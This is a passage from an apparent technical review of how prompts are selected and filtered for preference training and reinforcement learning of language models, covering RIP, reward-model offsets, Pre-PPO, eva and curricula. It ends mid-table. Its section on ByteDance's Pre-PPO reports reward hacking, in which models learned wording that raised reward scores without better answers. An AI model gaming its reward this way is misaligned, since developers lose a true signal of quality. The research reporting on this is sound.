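Assuming each filter on its own kept half of the prompts, as a median cutoff would, filtering by worst score removed about 88% of the prompts that GPT-4 considered low quality, filtering by length removed 77%, and filtering by the gap removed 58%. Discarding half of the prompts at random would have removed 50% of the low-quality ones, so filtering by the gap was only slightly better than chance, while filtering by worst score was much better.

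This is strong evidence that score differences between prompts can be useful, but it doesn't show that the offsets are small. RIP filters prompts, so an offset that reflects the quality of the prompt would help. Suppose a reward model lowers the score of every response to a garbled prompt, even a sensible request for clarification. The score would underrate that response, but it would help a developer remove garbled prompts.

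*Instruction Quality Matters* (Lee, Lee and Chang, 2026) provides data that help explain why the gap is a weaker sign. A language model rated the quality of 1,500 instructions from the UltraFeedback dataset, Llama 3 8B wrote up to 16 responses to each, and a reward model scored the responses.

| Rated quality of the instruction | Average best of 16 | Average worst of 16 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.150 | 0.092 | 0.058 |
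| Low | 0.128 | 0.063 | 0.065 |

Low-quality instructions lowered the best score by about 0.022 and the worst by about 0.030, so the gap between them grew by only 0.008. Most of the difference was a downward shift in the whole range of scores. Offsets or worse responses could cause this shift, but a filter that uses only the gap ignores it in either case.

Measures that offsets do not affect can still work well. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorted instructions by one such measure, the variance of scores across responses from five language models. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated the responses from 0 to 9, and the instructions were split into groups with variances of up to 1.5, between 1.5 and 3, and above 3. Each experiment used 30,000 preference pairs, so differences in the amount of data cannot explain the results. The low-variance group did best on every benchmark, by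 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 on Arena-Hard.

The rating scale complicates this result. Ratings cannot go above 9, so instructions on which every model does very well will have low variance. Selecting for low variance may therefore also select for high scores. He and colleagues also recommend that both responses in a training pair be rated at least 8, which is a global threshold.

### Topics that RIP removes

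When RIP filtered on the worst score and kept half of the 20,000 prompts, only about four of the 2,454 unsafe ones remained. Yu and colleagues explain that the rejected responses to unsafe prompts are usually short and score low. Many of these responses are presumably refusals.

Taking the worst of 64 responses makes the filter very sensitive to occasional refusals. If a model refuses a request 5% of the time, the chance of at least one refusal in 64 attempts is

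1 − 0.95^64 ≈ 0.96

Even at a refusal rate of 1%, the chance of getting at least one refusal is 47%. One refusal can be enough to remove a prompt that the model usually answers well.

A refusal can also be the best response to a dangerous request, but it will probably score lower than a detailed answer to a harmless question. A global threshold compares scores across prompts, so it removes nearly all the examples that could teach a model when to refuse. Yu and colleagues suggest that removing unsafe prompts could make the trained model safer, but they did not test this and recommend safety evaluations as future work. AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and WildBench measure general helpfulness, so high scores on them don't show whether the model became safer.

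The filter also removed other recognisable kinds of prompt. Yu and colleagues plotted the prompts by similarity and examined four clusters that disappeared when they filtered on the worst response's score and length:

- 646 requests for a very short reply to a chat message
- 804 fragments of film scripts with no instruction
- 279 prompts that were mostly excerpts from stories, also without an instruction
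- 466 requests for comic stories about fictional characters, many of them crude

Together these make up 11% of the dataset. The fragments and excerpts are unclear, and removing them fits the purpose of RIP. The requests for short replies are clear, but good replies to them are too short to reach the length cutoff. For the comic stories, Yu and colleagues blame the 8B model's tendency to avoid detailed answers, which they say makes these prompts less useful for training it on its own responses. Removing them is reasonable for DPO, but some reinforcement learning methods deliberately select low-scoring prompts.

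Filtering by the gap removed different subjects, including code with no instructions and short technical questions, such as how to fix an access error when uploading files. Filtering by a measure free of offsets can still change the topic mix, because responses vary more on some subjects than on others. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that prompts with large gaps are not necessarily bad.

The loss of stories did not make the trained model worse at creative tasks. WildBench reports results for five kinds of task:

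| Task | Unfiltered | RIP | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative tasks | 51.8 | 56.7 | +4.9 |
| Planning and reasoning | 44.2 | 48.8 | +4.6 |
| Mathematics and data analysis | 32.2 | 36.6 | +4.4 |
| Information seeking | 50.0 | 51.6 | +1.6 |
| Coding and debugging | 37.1 | 41.4 | +4.3 |

Creative tasks improved most, even though the filter had removed many creative prompts. Perhaps the remaining ones were better examples, or what the model learned on other subjects carried over. Removing many prompts on a topic does not always harm performance on it. WildBench leaves out the kinds of prompts that RIP removed most thoroughly, such as requests a model should refuse, so it does not measure how performance on those changed.

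### Generating prompts from the ones that pass

Yu and colleagues also used RIP to produce new prompts. In Self-RIP, the 8B model is given eight randomly chosen prompts that passed the filter and writes another in the same style. For comparison, they used Self-Instruct, a standard method, to generate prompts in the same way from unfiltered WildChat examples. They then filtered both sets of 20,000 prompts, using the original cutoffs for score and length but no limit on the gap.

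| Examples used to generate prompts | Filtered afterwards | Prompts | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | No | 20,000 | 49.1 | 38.5 | 41.0 |
| Unfiltered | Yes | 16,261 | 58.3 | 40.9 | 44.1 |
| Passed RIP | No | 20,000 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 44.8 |
| Passed RIP | Yes | 18,812 | 60.2 | 42.1 | 42.5 |

Starting from filtered examples clearly helped when there was no second filter. Applying the second filter to those prompts raised the AlpacaEval 2 result by 6.6 points but lowered the other two results, so it is unclear whether the second filter helps.

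The pass rates may be more informative. About 34% of the original WildChat prompts met the cutoffs for score and length, compared with 81% of the prompts generated from unfiltered examples and 94% of those generated from filtered ones. Language models evidently write prompts that are easier for them to answer at length. If filtering changes the mix of topics in the examples, that change carries over to the new prompts, because the model imitates the examples.

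### Keeping the best of 32 instructions

In *CoT-Self-Instruct*, a follow-up published in July 2025, several of the same researchers write that RIP's global threshold shifted the distribution of topics because scores were distributed differently in each category (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025). They had used the method themselves, but they don't say which topics became more or less common, or by how much.

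They solved this by comparing generated instructions only within small groups. They began with about 4,000 WildChat prompts that had already passed RIP. Llama 3.3 70B sorted these into eight categories, such as "Writing & Storytelling" and "Technical & Programming". They then built 5,000 few-shot prompts, each with two examples from the same category. A language model generated 32 new instructions from each few-shot prompt by listing what the examples had in common, planning a new instruction and then writing it.

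The reward model Athene-RM-8B scored several responses to each instruction, and the lowest of these scores became the instruction's score. Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues kept the highest-scoring instruction from each group of 32. This gave them exactly 5,000 instructions, one from each few-shot prompt.

We can see what this does by splitting an instruction's offset into a part that its whole category has in common and a part of its own:

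b(x) = b_category + b_own(x)

All 32 instructions in a group should belong to roughly the same category, so b_category cancels when their scores are compared. Each group also supplies one instruction whatever its scores are, which fixes the share of every category. If 20% of the few-shot prompts contain programming examples, about 20% of the final instructions will be about programming.

The other part, b_own(x), does not cancel, because the 32 instructions are still different prompts. Since only one in 32 is kept, any remaining offset has a large effect. Suppose half of the instructions in a group ask for short programs and half ask for explanations of code, and their scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. If the offset is 1 higher for explanations, the kept instruction will ask for an explanation about 90% of the time, even if the instructions are equally good.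 The topic mix within a category could therefore shift a lot while the eight category shares stay the same.

The method also doesn't correct an earlier shift in topics. Its examples came from a version of WildChat already filtered by RIP's global threshold, so they lacked any topics that the filter had removed. To restore those topics, a developer would have to start from unfiltered prompts or choose how many few-shot prompts to build for each category.

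Each model in the results below was trained on 5,000 DPO pairs, and GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o both judged its responses. The average is over both judges and both benchmarks.

| Instructions | AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4 Turbo) | AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4o) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4 Turbo) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 49.1 | 43.0 | 52.7 | 42.6 | 46.8 |
| WildChat, filtered | 57.6 | 44.5 | 59.1 | 41.7 | 50.7 |
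| Self-Instruct | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.8 | 39.2 | 47.4 |
| Self-Instruct, filtered | 55.2 | 46.1 | 55.6 | 39.5 | 49.1 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | 58.5 | 48.6 | 62.0 | 46.7 | 53.9 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct, filtered | 63.2 | 49.4 | 60.2 | 45.8 | 54.7 |

Filtering helped most on the human prompts, which the paper attributes to their being noisier. Filtering the CoT-Self-Instruct prompts raised the average by only 0.8 points and slightly lowered the Arena-Hard results with both judges. Using a better method to write the instructions improved results far more than filtering did. No experiment compared the best-of-32 rule with a global threshold on the same instructions, so it is unknown whether preserving the category shares improved the trained models.

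For mathematics and science questions, Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues still applied a global threshold, removing questions whose lowest response score was below the median. This raised average accuracy on four tests from 53.0% to 56.2%. Accuracy was slightly higher, at 57.2%, when they instead removed questions if the answer written with the question differed from the most common answer in repeated attempts. This check works only for questions with a definite answer.

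### Rewriting low-scoring instructions

Lee and colleagues rewrite weak instructions instead of removing them. The language model being trained writes two responses to an instruction, and ArmoRM scores both. If the lower score is below 0.13, GPT-4o rates the instruction on seven criteria, including clarity, completeness and safety, and explains its faults. GPT-4o then uses these comments to rewrite the instruction, and the process starts again with two new responses. It stops when both responses score at least 0.13 or after three rounds.

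One example is the question "How long is the needle inside the monkey's ear?" The responses to it gave invented lengths of 2 and 2.5 centimetres. The rewritten question is about the typical length of needles in veterinary procedures on monkeys' ears, and the responses to that version are more plausible.

Rewriting preserves the topic mix better than filtering because it removes no instructions, so the mix can change only if a rewrite changes the subject. In a human check of 60 rewrites, 67% had the same intent as the original, 22% had a minor change and 8% had a major one. One major change turned a question about chopping vegetables with a corkscrew into an instruction about using a knife safely.

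An offset can still influence which instructions GPT-4o rewrites and when it stops rewriting them. Some rewrites may pass because their wording has a higher offset rather than because the instruction is better. To check whether the gains depended on ArmoRM alone, Lee and colleagues used it to select instructions and a different reward model to label the preference pairs. The rewritten data still raised the AlpacaEval 2 result from 11.71 to 13.86. With ArmoRM in both roles, the improvement was larger, from 11.90 to 18.78.

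Selecting instructions by score turned out to be unnecessary. In another experiment, GPT-4o rewrote every instruction once, regardless of score, and the result was 19.54, slightly higher than with selective rewriting. At the paper's estimate of $0.0026 per instruction for feedback and revision, rewriting all 32,000 would cost about $83, so a developer with a dataset of this size could avoid comparing scores across prompts at little extra cost.

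### Why RIP failed on UltraFeedback

Lee and colleagues also tried RIP on the same data. Compared with no filtering, it lowered the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 11.90 to 8.63, the win rate on MT-Bench from 39.7 to 29.7, and the win rate on Evol-Instruct from 33.3 to 23.9. This seems to contradict the original results, but the two experiments differed in many ways.

| | Yu, Yuan and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
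|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 20,000 from WildChat | 32,000 from UltraFeedback |
| Language model | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning |
| Responses per prompt | 64 | 2 |
| Reward model | ArmoRM | ArmoRM |
| RIP's cutoffs | Medians | Not reported |
| Prompts left after RIP | 4,538 | Not reported |
| AlpacaEval 2 before DPO | 20.9 | 7.15 |
| AlpacaEval 2, unfiltered | 48.4 | 11.90 |
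| AlpacaEval 2, RIP | 57.8 | 8.63 |

The absolute win rates are not comparable, partly because the models had different starting points. Several differences in setup might explain why RIP failed.

UltraFeedback was built for training, so it probably has fewer bad prompts to remove than WildChat, which contains whatever people typed, and discarding most of the data would help less. The score of the worst of two responses is also a noisier measure than the score of the worst of 64. In the original experiments, RIP's gain in average ArmoRM score fell from 0.0067 with 64 responses to 0.0039 with eight.

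The cutoffs may have been unsuitable too. Before rewriting, the lower of the two scores averaged 0.100 on UltraFeedback. The median for the worst of 64 responses on WildChat was higher, at 0.126, even though the worst of 64 should normally be lower than the worst of two. The weaker language model probably explains much of this difference. If Lee and colleagues reused the WildChat cutoff instead of computing new medians, it would have removed far more than half of the prompts.

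Losing data may have lowered the score in this setup, whichever prompts the filter removed. A simpler filter based on reward scores also did worse than no filtering, at 9.00. When Lee and colleagues filtered the rewritten dataset, the result fell from 18.78 to 10.09, although rewriting should already have repaired many of the bad instructions. These results make it less likely that the problem is specific to RIP. By contrast, He and colleagues, who drew some of their instructions from UltraFeedback, found that selection helped when the number of training pairs stayed the same.

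The size of the drop in scores from RIP is also uncertain. In another experiment by Lee and colleagues, also with Llama 3 8B and DPO, training on original UltraFeedback instructions gave 17.59 instead of 11.90. That difference is larger than the one between RIP and no filtering. Still, scores fell on all three benchmarks, which suggests that RIP did harm the model here.

RIP is therefore most promising when a developer has far more prompts than the training run needs and many of them are bad. The developer should reset the cutoffs for each language model and each number of responses per prompt. Training on a random subset of the same size would be a useful control.

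## Choosing and ordering prompts for reinforcement learning

During reinforcement learning, a language model keeps writing new responses and learning from their scores, so it may later learn nothing from a prompt that was useful early in training. Many developers therefore use a prompt curriculum, a rule for which prompts the model practises on and in what order. Most curricula aim for prompts that are neither too easy nor too hard. For mathematics problems, a program can measure difficulty by checking the model's answers. No program can do this for essays or advice, so developers often treat a low reward score as a sign that the prompt is hard, but a low prompt offset also lowers scores.

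### Why very easy and very hard prompts waste effort

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. For each prompt, the language model writes K responses, and GRPO converts their scores into advantages:

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / s

where r_i is the score of response i, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the K scores. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all K responses get the same score, every advantage is zero, and the prompt gives no information about which responses are better.

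Suppose a program gives each response 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and a share p are correct. The standard deviation is then √(p(1 − p)), which gives

advantage of a correct response = √((1 − p) / p)

advantage of a wrong response = −√(p / (1 − p))

The average size of the advantages is 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of responses that are correct. This is 1 when half are correct, 0.6 when a tenth are, and 0 when all or none are. *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (2026) gives each problem a priority of p(1 − p), so the model practises most on problems it solves about half the time.

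Very easy or very hard prompts are wasteful because the developer has to generate the responses before finding out that they all have the same score. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, eight attempts will include both correct and wrong answers only about 34% of the time. At a 1% success rate, this drops to about 8%.

In *Train at the Moving Edge*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this waste. Dynamic sampling, a standard method, generates responses first and then discards prompts whose responses all have the same result. Training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model this way took 13.1 million responses and 198 hours. Their method, which predicts which prompts will be useful before generating any responses, took 3.9 million responses and 86 hours. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks was 59.7%, compared with 57.8% for dynamic sampling. They also found that the usefulness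 of many prompts changed between steps 500 and 1,000, so a developer can't choose a curriculum once and leave it unchanged.

### Pass rates and learned scores

A pass rate means the same thing on every prompt. A rate of 0.2 means one attempt in five succeeded, whether the task was algebra or programming. The scale has no free constant, because 0 always means every attempt failed and 1 always means every attempt succeeded.

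A pass rate measures how hard a prompt is for a particular model and number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) sorts problems into difficulty groups using up to 256 attempts at each. The group of problems the model could not solve shrank over three rounds of training. With only eight attempts per problem, that group would have been larger.

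A problem can also have a low pass rate because its answer key is wrong, so that even an excellent model appears to fail, and the pass rate alone doesn't separate these problems from hard ones. *GLM-4.5* (2025), the report on a Chinese open-weight language model, describes a curriculum that moves from moderately difficult problems to harder ones. In a test on a smaller model, results kept improving with this curriculum after they had levelled off with moderate problems alone. The developers took the harder problems only from a pool with verified answers, which removes one common reason for a pass rate of zero.

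The average learned score of a prompt's responses includes the prompt offset, so a rule that picks the lowest averages will pick prompts with low offsets as well as prompts the model answers badly.

Meta encountered this problem while training the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that choosing the prompts with the lowest average reward was unreliable and over-represented roleplay and romantic prompts by a factor of four. The reward model was a Bradley–Terry model, so low offsets for these prompts could explain this, but the language model may also have been worse at these conversations. The team came to prefer prompts whose responses varied most in score, although another passage of the paper still lists low scores as a reason for choosing a prompt.

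With GRPO, the offset affects which prompts the model trains on but not what it learns from each one. *SPROUT* (Hu, Mehra and Mussmann, 2026) points out that subtracting the group's mean reward removes a prompt's absolute difficulty from the advantages. This subtraction also removes the offset, but a curriculum that picks prompts with low scores is still affected by it.

### Pre-PPO at ByteDance

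Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) describe a low-score curriculum in detail in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They started with one million prompts and added about five million more, mostly open-source prompts for mathematics, coding, instruction following and creative writing. They trained with PPO, and the extra prompts didn't improve the smaller model's overall test score, which stayed at 37.7. Performance peaked at around step 3,500 and then declined.

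To find out why, they examined the scores on the new prompts. The scores came from a generative reward model that compares each response with a reference response to the same prompt and returns a number from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the two are equally good. For reasoning tasks, the reference was a known correct answer. For other tasks, the language model wrote several responses before reinforcement learning, and a Bradley–Terry reward model picked the best as the reference.

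About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5 for both sizes of language model. Taken literally, this means the models beat the references on almost every prompt. That is suspicious because a response can hardly be better than a correct answer, and beating the best of several responses is also difficult. If the judge is accurate, a new response from the model that wrote N candidates will beat the best of them only about once in N + 1 attempts.

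Shen and colleagues read the responses and found that many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the references. The models had learned patterns of wording that raised the score without improving the answer, which is called reward hacking. This hacking was more frequent and severe at higher scores.

The researchers' solution, Pre-PPO, keeps the prompts with the lowest scores, on the theory that these are harder for the model and less prone to reward hacking. The distribution of scores varied between domains, so they normalised scores within each domain before choosing. They kept the lowest 10% of the new prompts, about half a million, added these to the original million and trained again. To save computing time, they selected prompts with the smaller model and used the same selection for the larger one.

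They also changed the order of training, starting with coding prompts alone, gradually adding mathematics, and then using the full mix. The table compares training that uses both changes to PPO on the original million prompts. The models have about 25 billion and 150 billion parameters. The second test set is harder than the first.

| Test | Overall, original | Overall, new method | STEM | Coding |
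|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, first test set | 37.7 | 38.8 | 48.8 → 50.4 | 50.9 → 53.3 |
| Large model, first test set | 49.7 | 50.8 | 55.6 → 56.5 | 55.5 → 58.7 |
| Small model, second test set | 23.9 | 25.1 | 26.5 → 29.5 | 41.2 → 42.3 |
| Large model, second test set | 34.0 | 35.4 | 28.0 → 31.9 | 48.5 → 50.7 |
| Large model, human evaluation | 64.4 | 67.6 | 76.7 → 80.6 | 67.2 → 71.0 |

The gains are modest but consistent across both model sizes. In the human evaluation, the overall improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but of the five abilities rated, only STEM showed a significant improvement.

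### How much the prompt selection contributed

Shen and colleagues also tested Pre-PPO without the change in training order. These are the large model's results on the harder test set:

| Ability | Original prompts | Pre-PPO alone | Pre-PPO and early coding and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 34.0 | 35.1 | 35.4 |
| STEM | 28.0 | 30.8 | 31.9 |
| Coding | 48.5 | 49.5 | 50.7 |
| Logical reasoning | 29.5 | 31.3 | 31.2 |
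| Instruction following | 36.3 | 35.9 | 36.4 |
| Unfamiliar tasks | 35.0 | 37.9 | 37.1 |

Prompt selection accounts for 1.1 of the 1.4 points gained overall. Training order accounts for about half of the gain in coding but adds little to the overall score. For the first 2,000 steps, the small model performed about as well with Pre-PPO as with the original prompts. With Pre-PPO, it then kept improving until step 4,000, while the original run levelled off. This fits the theory that reward hacking, which gets worse as training goes on, had been limiting progress.

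Performance was lower when the researchers kept 20% or 50% of the new prompts than when they kept 10%. They conclude that good training prompts are scarce, but they did not test a random 10% of the new prompts. Adding all five million didn't help in the first run, but the original prompts made up only a sixth of the data in that run, compared with about two thirds under Pre-PPO. Some of Pre-PPO's gain could therefore come from adding fewer prompts rather than from adding the lowest-scoring ones.

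A further analysis by Shen and colleagues suggests that the selection rule was most useful for creative tasks. They looked at how much the responses to each prompt differed in wording. The creative writing and roleplay prompts that Pre-PPO had removed had responses that differed greatly, while the responses to the removed mathematics and logic prompts differed only slightly. Putting the mathematics and logic prompts back improved overall performance a little. A high score was apparently a poor reason to discard a prompt with a known correct answer, but a better one when the reference was another model response.

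### Why comparing with a reference does not make domains equal

The score in Pre-PPO compares a response with a reference response to the same prompt, so it should not contain a prompt offset, but it does depend on the quality of the reference. Suppose a coding answer and a poem both have a quality of 2 on a common scale. The coding reference is an expert solution with a quality of 3, and the poem's reference is an earlier model response with a quality of 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the coding answer then scores σ(2 − 3) ≈ 0.27 and the poem scores σ(2 − 1) ≈ 0.73. A curriculum that treats low-scoring prompts as harder will choose the coding prompt, although the model did equally well on both.

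Normalising within each domain corrects for a difference that affects the whole domain, but references also vary in quality within a domain. A prompt will look difficult if one of its candidate responses happened to be excellent, because the reference will be hard to beat, and it will look easy if all the candidates were poor.

Some scores were also more reliable than others. When programs checked the answers, test results improved throughout training. When a generative reward model used correct answers as references, test results improved until about step 2,800. When it used model responses as references, test results began to decline after about step 2,100. A score of 0.8 on a creative prompt was therefore weaker evidence of a good response than 0.8 on a mathematics problem.

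### Which selection rules the offset affects

A developer who samples several responses to each prompt can choose prompts in a number of ways:

| Prompts chosen | Measure | Effect of the prompt offset | What else affects the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average score | r̄(x) | Included in full | Difficulty, defects in the prompt |
| Lowest worst score | lowest r(x, y) | Included in full | Rare failures and refusals |
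| Lowest score against a reference | r̄(x) − r(x, y_ref) | Cancels | Strength of the reference |
| Widest spread | variance, or highest minus lowest | Cancels | Scoring errors, unclear prompts |
| Largest shortfall | stronger model's score minus own score | Cancels | Strength and style of the stronger model |

The shortfall rule predates Pre-PPO. In *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) had their own language model and GPT-4 answer the same prompts, scored both responses with an existing reward model, and kept a prompt only if GPT-4's response scored higher by more than a set margin. They assumed their model had nothing more to learn from a prompt if the two answers were about equally good. The filter removed about 10% of the prompts. They used the rest to collect data for a new reward model rather than for reinforcement learning,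 and did not test the filter separately.

There is also a theoretical reason to prefer a wide spread. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) describes a result by Razin and colleagues that, for any bounded reward model, training is faster when the rewards of the initial model's responses vary more. But the variance of learned scores includes the reward model's errors. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so scores of 0.50 and 0.51 produce the same advantages as scores of 0 and 1, even if the difference between 0.50 and 0.51 is noise.

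### eva: choosing prompts by the gap

An early curriculum based on learned rewards was eva, which Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, developed at Google DeepMind. It treats training as a game in which a creator proposes prompts and a solver answers them. The creator looks for prompts with high regret, meaning that the solver falls far short of the best possible response. Nobody knows the best possible response, so eva uses the best one sampled so far:

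weight of x = highest score for x − lowest score for x

The creator samples prompts in proportion to this weight, has a language model write variations on them, and gives the variations to the solver. When training runs continuously, eva uses the average score instead of the lowest, and the offset cancels in both versions.

Ye and colleagues tested several weights on Gemma 2 9B, using ArmoRM as the reward model and 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. All the models in the table had already completed one round of DPO, and all but the first then trained on new variations of the chosen prompts.

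| Prompts favoured | Includes offset | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second round | – | 51.6 | 55.01 |
| All equally | – | 57.5 | 53.43 |
| High average score | Yes | 58.5 | 55.01 |
| Low average score | Yes | 56.7 | 55.04 |
| High variance | No | 54.8 | 54.58 |
| Large gap, best to worst | No | 60.1 | 55.35 |
| Large gap, best to average | No | 60.0 | 56.01 |
| Small gap, best to worst | No | 52.3 | 53.84 |

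Choosing prompts by the gap gave the best results on both benchmarks, but rewriting the prompts contributed more than choosing them. Rewriting randomly chosen prompts added 5.9 points on Arena-Hard, and choosing them by the gap added another 2.6. Training on the chosen prompts without rewriting them gave a score of only 55.3.

The results for average scores provide little evidence about offsets. ArmoRM's scores fall in a narrow range, so drawing prompts in proportion to their averages is almost the same as drawing them uniformly at random. A prompt with an average of 0.15 is only 1.25 times as likely to be chosen as one with an average of 0.12. When prompts are drawn in proportion to their gaps instead, one with a gap of 0.06 is three times as likely to be chosen as one with a gap of 0.02. Keeping only the lowest-scoring 10% of prompts, as Pre-PPO does, changes the mix of prompts much more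 than drawing in proportion to averages.

Variance did worse than random choice while the gap did better, which is surprising because both measure spread. Doubling the gap roughly quadruples the variance, so weighting by variance concentrates training on a few prompts with extreme spread. The result may also be partly chance, because Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts.

Although the gap is free of offsets, eva still changed the topic mix, increasingly favouring mathematics and coding over several rounds.

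### Curricula from 2026

Recent curricula rely less on a single learned score. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (Kim, Ho and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model on 4,000 WildChat prompts. A larger model scored each response from 0 to 100 against a list of criteria written for that prompt. Before each pass through the data, the larger model compared two responses to every prompt. If it rated neither as better, it added a requirement to make the prompt harder.

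One prompt asked for a friendly email reminding an employee that absences of more than two days require a doctor's note. Every response scored 100, so the model could not learn from it. After the tutor added a requirement to name the company policy, the average fell to 92.5 and the scores varied.

On this scale, a high average score tends to go with a small spread. Prompts that the tutor classified as too easy had an average score of 90.8 and a typical standard deviation of 6.2, compared with 78.2 and 10.0 for the others. This pattern is likely on a scale with a maximum, because the scores of good responses cluster near the top. Bradley–Terry scores have no maximum, so a high average there doesn't indicate that the model can no longer improve.

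Kim and colleagues also adapted eva to their setup. Averaged over five measures of instruction following, it scored 51.04, compared with 51.96 for their own method and 50.51 for training on unchanged prompts. In a separate comparison, they varied only how they chose the prompts to make harder, and averaged three of the measures:

| Prompts made harder | Average |
|---|---|
| Two responses judged equally good | 43.19 |
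| Random choice | 42.82 |
| Two responses from a stronger model judged equally good | 42.81 |
| Lowest variance in score | 42.54 |
| All prompts | 42.13 |

Low variance was no better than random choice at finding prompts that were too easy, though all these differences are small. The stronger model's responses did not help either, probably because they show what is easy for that model rather than for the model being trained. This result does not test the shortfall rule, which compares the two models' responses.

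*SPROUT* describes two other methods from 2026 that choose prompts for image generation, one by the level of their rewards and the other by the spread. AdaGRPO generates one trial image per prompt and picks the prompt whose reward is closest to the model's recent average. Because this compares reward levels, any offset in the reward would affect the choice. CGPO favours prompts whose past rewards have a high variance. Variance removes the offset, but it can't be calculated for prompts the model has never tried.

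Hu and colleagues instead measure how strongly each prompt's images change the model during training and train a small text model to predict this for new prompts. GRPO-style training removes each prompt's reward offset before updating the model, so the predictor cannot learn to favour prompts because of it. Their method reached the same final score as random selection with about 44% as many training steps.

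For open-ended tasks, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) applies the curriculum to the criteria for judging responses rather than to the prompts. Changing the criteria during training makes it harder for the model to exploit any one of them.

### Hard prompts and defective prompts

Pre-PPO keeps the lowest-scoring prompts, while RIP improved results by removing prompts whose worst response scored low. Both can work because a low score may come from a hard prompt that is worth training on or a defective one that isn't.

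Whether low-scoring prompts are more often hard or defective depends on their source. In this invented example, the lowest-scoring group contains 80% of the hard prompts, 80% of the defective ones and 10% of the ordinary ones.

| | Curated collection | Raw conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 200 | 50 |
| Defective prompts | 20 | 300 |
| Ordinary prompts | 780 | 650 |
| Hard prompts in the low-scoring group | 63% | 12% |
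| Defective prompts in the low-scoring group | 6% | 70% |

It makes sense to keep the low-scoring group in the curated collection but remove it from the raw conversations. The real datasets differed in roughly this way, since many of ByteDance's new prompts were mathematics and coding problems, while RIP's came from the raw conversations in WildChat.

High scores also meant different things in the ByteDance and RIP work. ByteDance found that many came from reward hacking, so avoiding high-scoring prompts also avoided those where the reward model was easiest to exploit. RIP scored responses from a model that had not yet trained against the reward model scoring them, so it had less opportunity to learn to exploit it.

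The value of a hard prompt also depends on the training method. RIP uses DPO to train the model on a fixed pair of responses for each prompt. If the model's best attempt at a hard prompt is bad, this trains it to prefer one bad response to another. With PPO, the model generates new responses throughout training, so it may later find a better answer to a prompt it failed at first and learn from it.

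When Meta trained its chat characters, it used low reward model scores both to exclude prompts and to select them. For the fine-tuning data, Nie and colleagues sampled several responses to each prompt and kept the best one, dropping the prompt if no response scored above a threshold. For reinforcement learning, they looked for prompts with low or widely varying scores. This is reasonable, since fine-tuning needs good examples to imitate and reinforcement learning needs room for improvement. But the threshold and the low-score rule both compare Bradley–Terry scores across prompts, so a topic whose scores have a low offset could be removed from the fine-tuning data and over-represented in reinforcement learning.

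The gap in reward between responses to a prompt is as ambiguous as a low score. eva favours prompts with a large gap, while RIP removes them, although both used ArmoRM and DPO. A large gap may mean that the model can answer well but doesn't do so reliably, or, as RIP assumes, that the prompt is unclear. Unclear prompts are probably less common in UltraFeedback, which eva used, than in WildChat. Removing the offset is therefore not enough to show whether a prompt is worth keeping.

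Human ratings support part of the case for using prompts' average reward scores. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski selected 454 responses from HelpSteer, subtracting each prompt's average score first meant that 29 to 102 fewer came from the third of prompts with the best-rated responses, depending on the reward model. But like low reward scores, low ratings don't show whether a prompt was hard or defective.

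A stronger model's response can help to separate the two. These scores are invented:

| Prompt | Own average | Stronger model | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A difficult geometry problem | −1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| "Fix this code", with no code attached | −1.0 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| A romantic scene with a low offset, written well | −1.0 | −0.7 | 0.3 |

A rule based on the average treats all three prompts alike, but a rule based on the shortfall keeps only the geometry problem. It rejects one of the remaining prompts because no model can answer it properly, and the other because the model already answers it well. The shortfall rule fails when the stronger model cannot solve the problem either, or when the reward model scores the stronger model higher only for its style. Before using any of these rules, a developer can read a sample of the highest- and lowest-scoring prompts in each domain, with their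 responses. ByteDance discovered this way that many of its high scores were false.

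## Average reward as a measure of model quality

Mean reward gives developers a cheap way to check whether training has improved a language model. For a model A, it is

R̄_A = (1/n) Σ r(x_i, y_i)

Here model A writes response y_i to prompt x_i, and n is the number of prompts. Mean reward is a natural metric to report because reinforcement learning trains the model to increase it. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early family of chat models, describes the aim of training as maximizing the expected reward over prompts and responses, minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

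### Why offsets cancel when two models answer the same prompts

Suppose models A and B answer the same n prompts and one reward model scores both. Adding an offset b(x) to every score for prompt x raises both averages by b̄, the average offset of the n prompts:

(R̄_A + b̄) − (R̄_B + b̄) = R̄_A − R̄_B

The difference stays the same however large or irregular the offsets are. The invented reward models M and N from earlier, for example, agree on every preference but have different offsets. Language model A answers the arithmetic prompt correctly but writes a weaker poem than language model B, which gets the arithmetic wrong.

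| Reward model | Mean reward of A | Mean reward of B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
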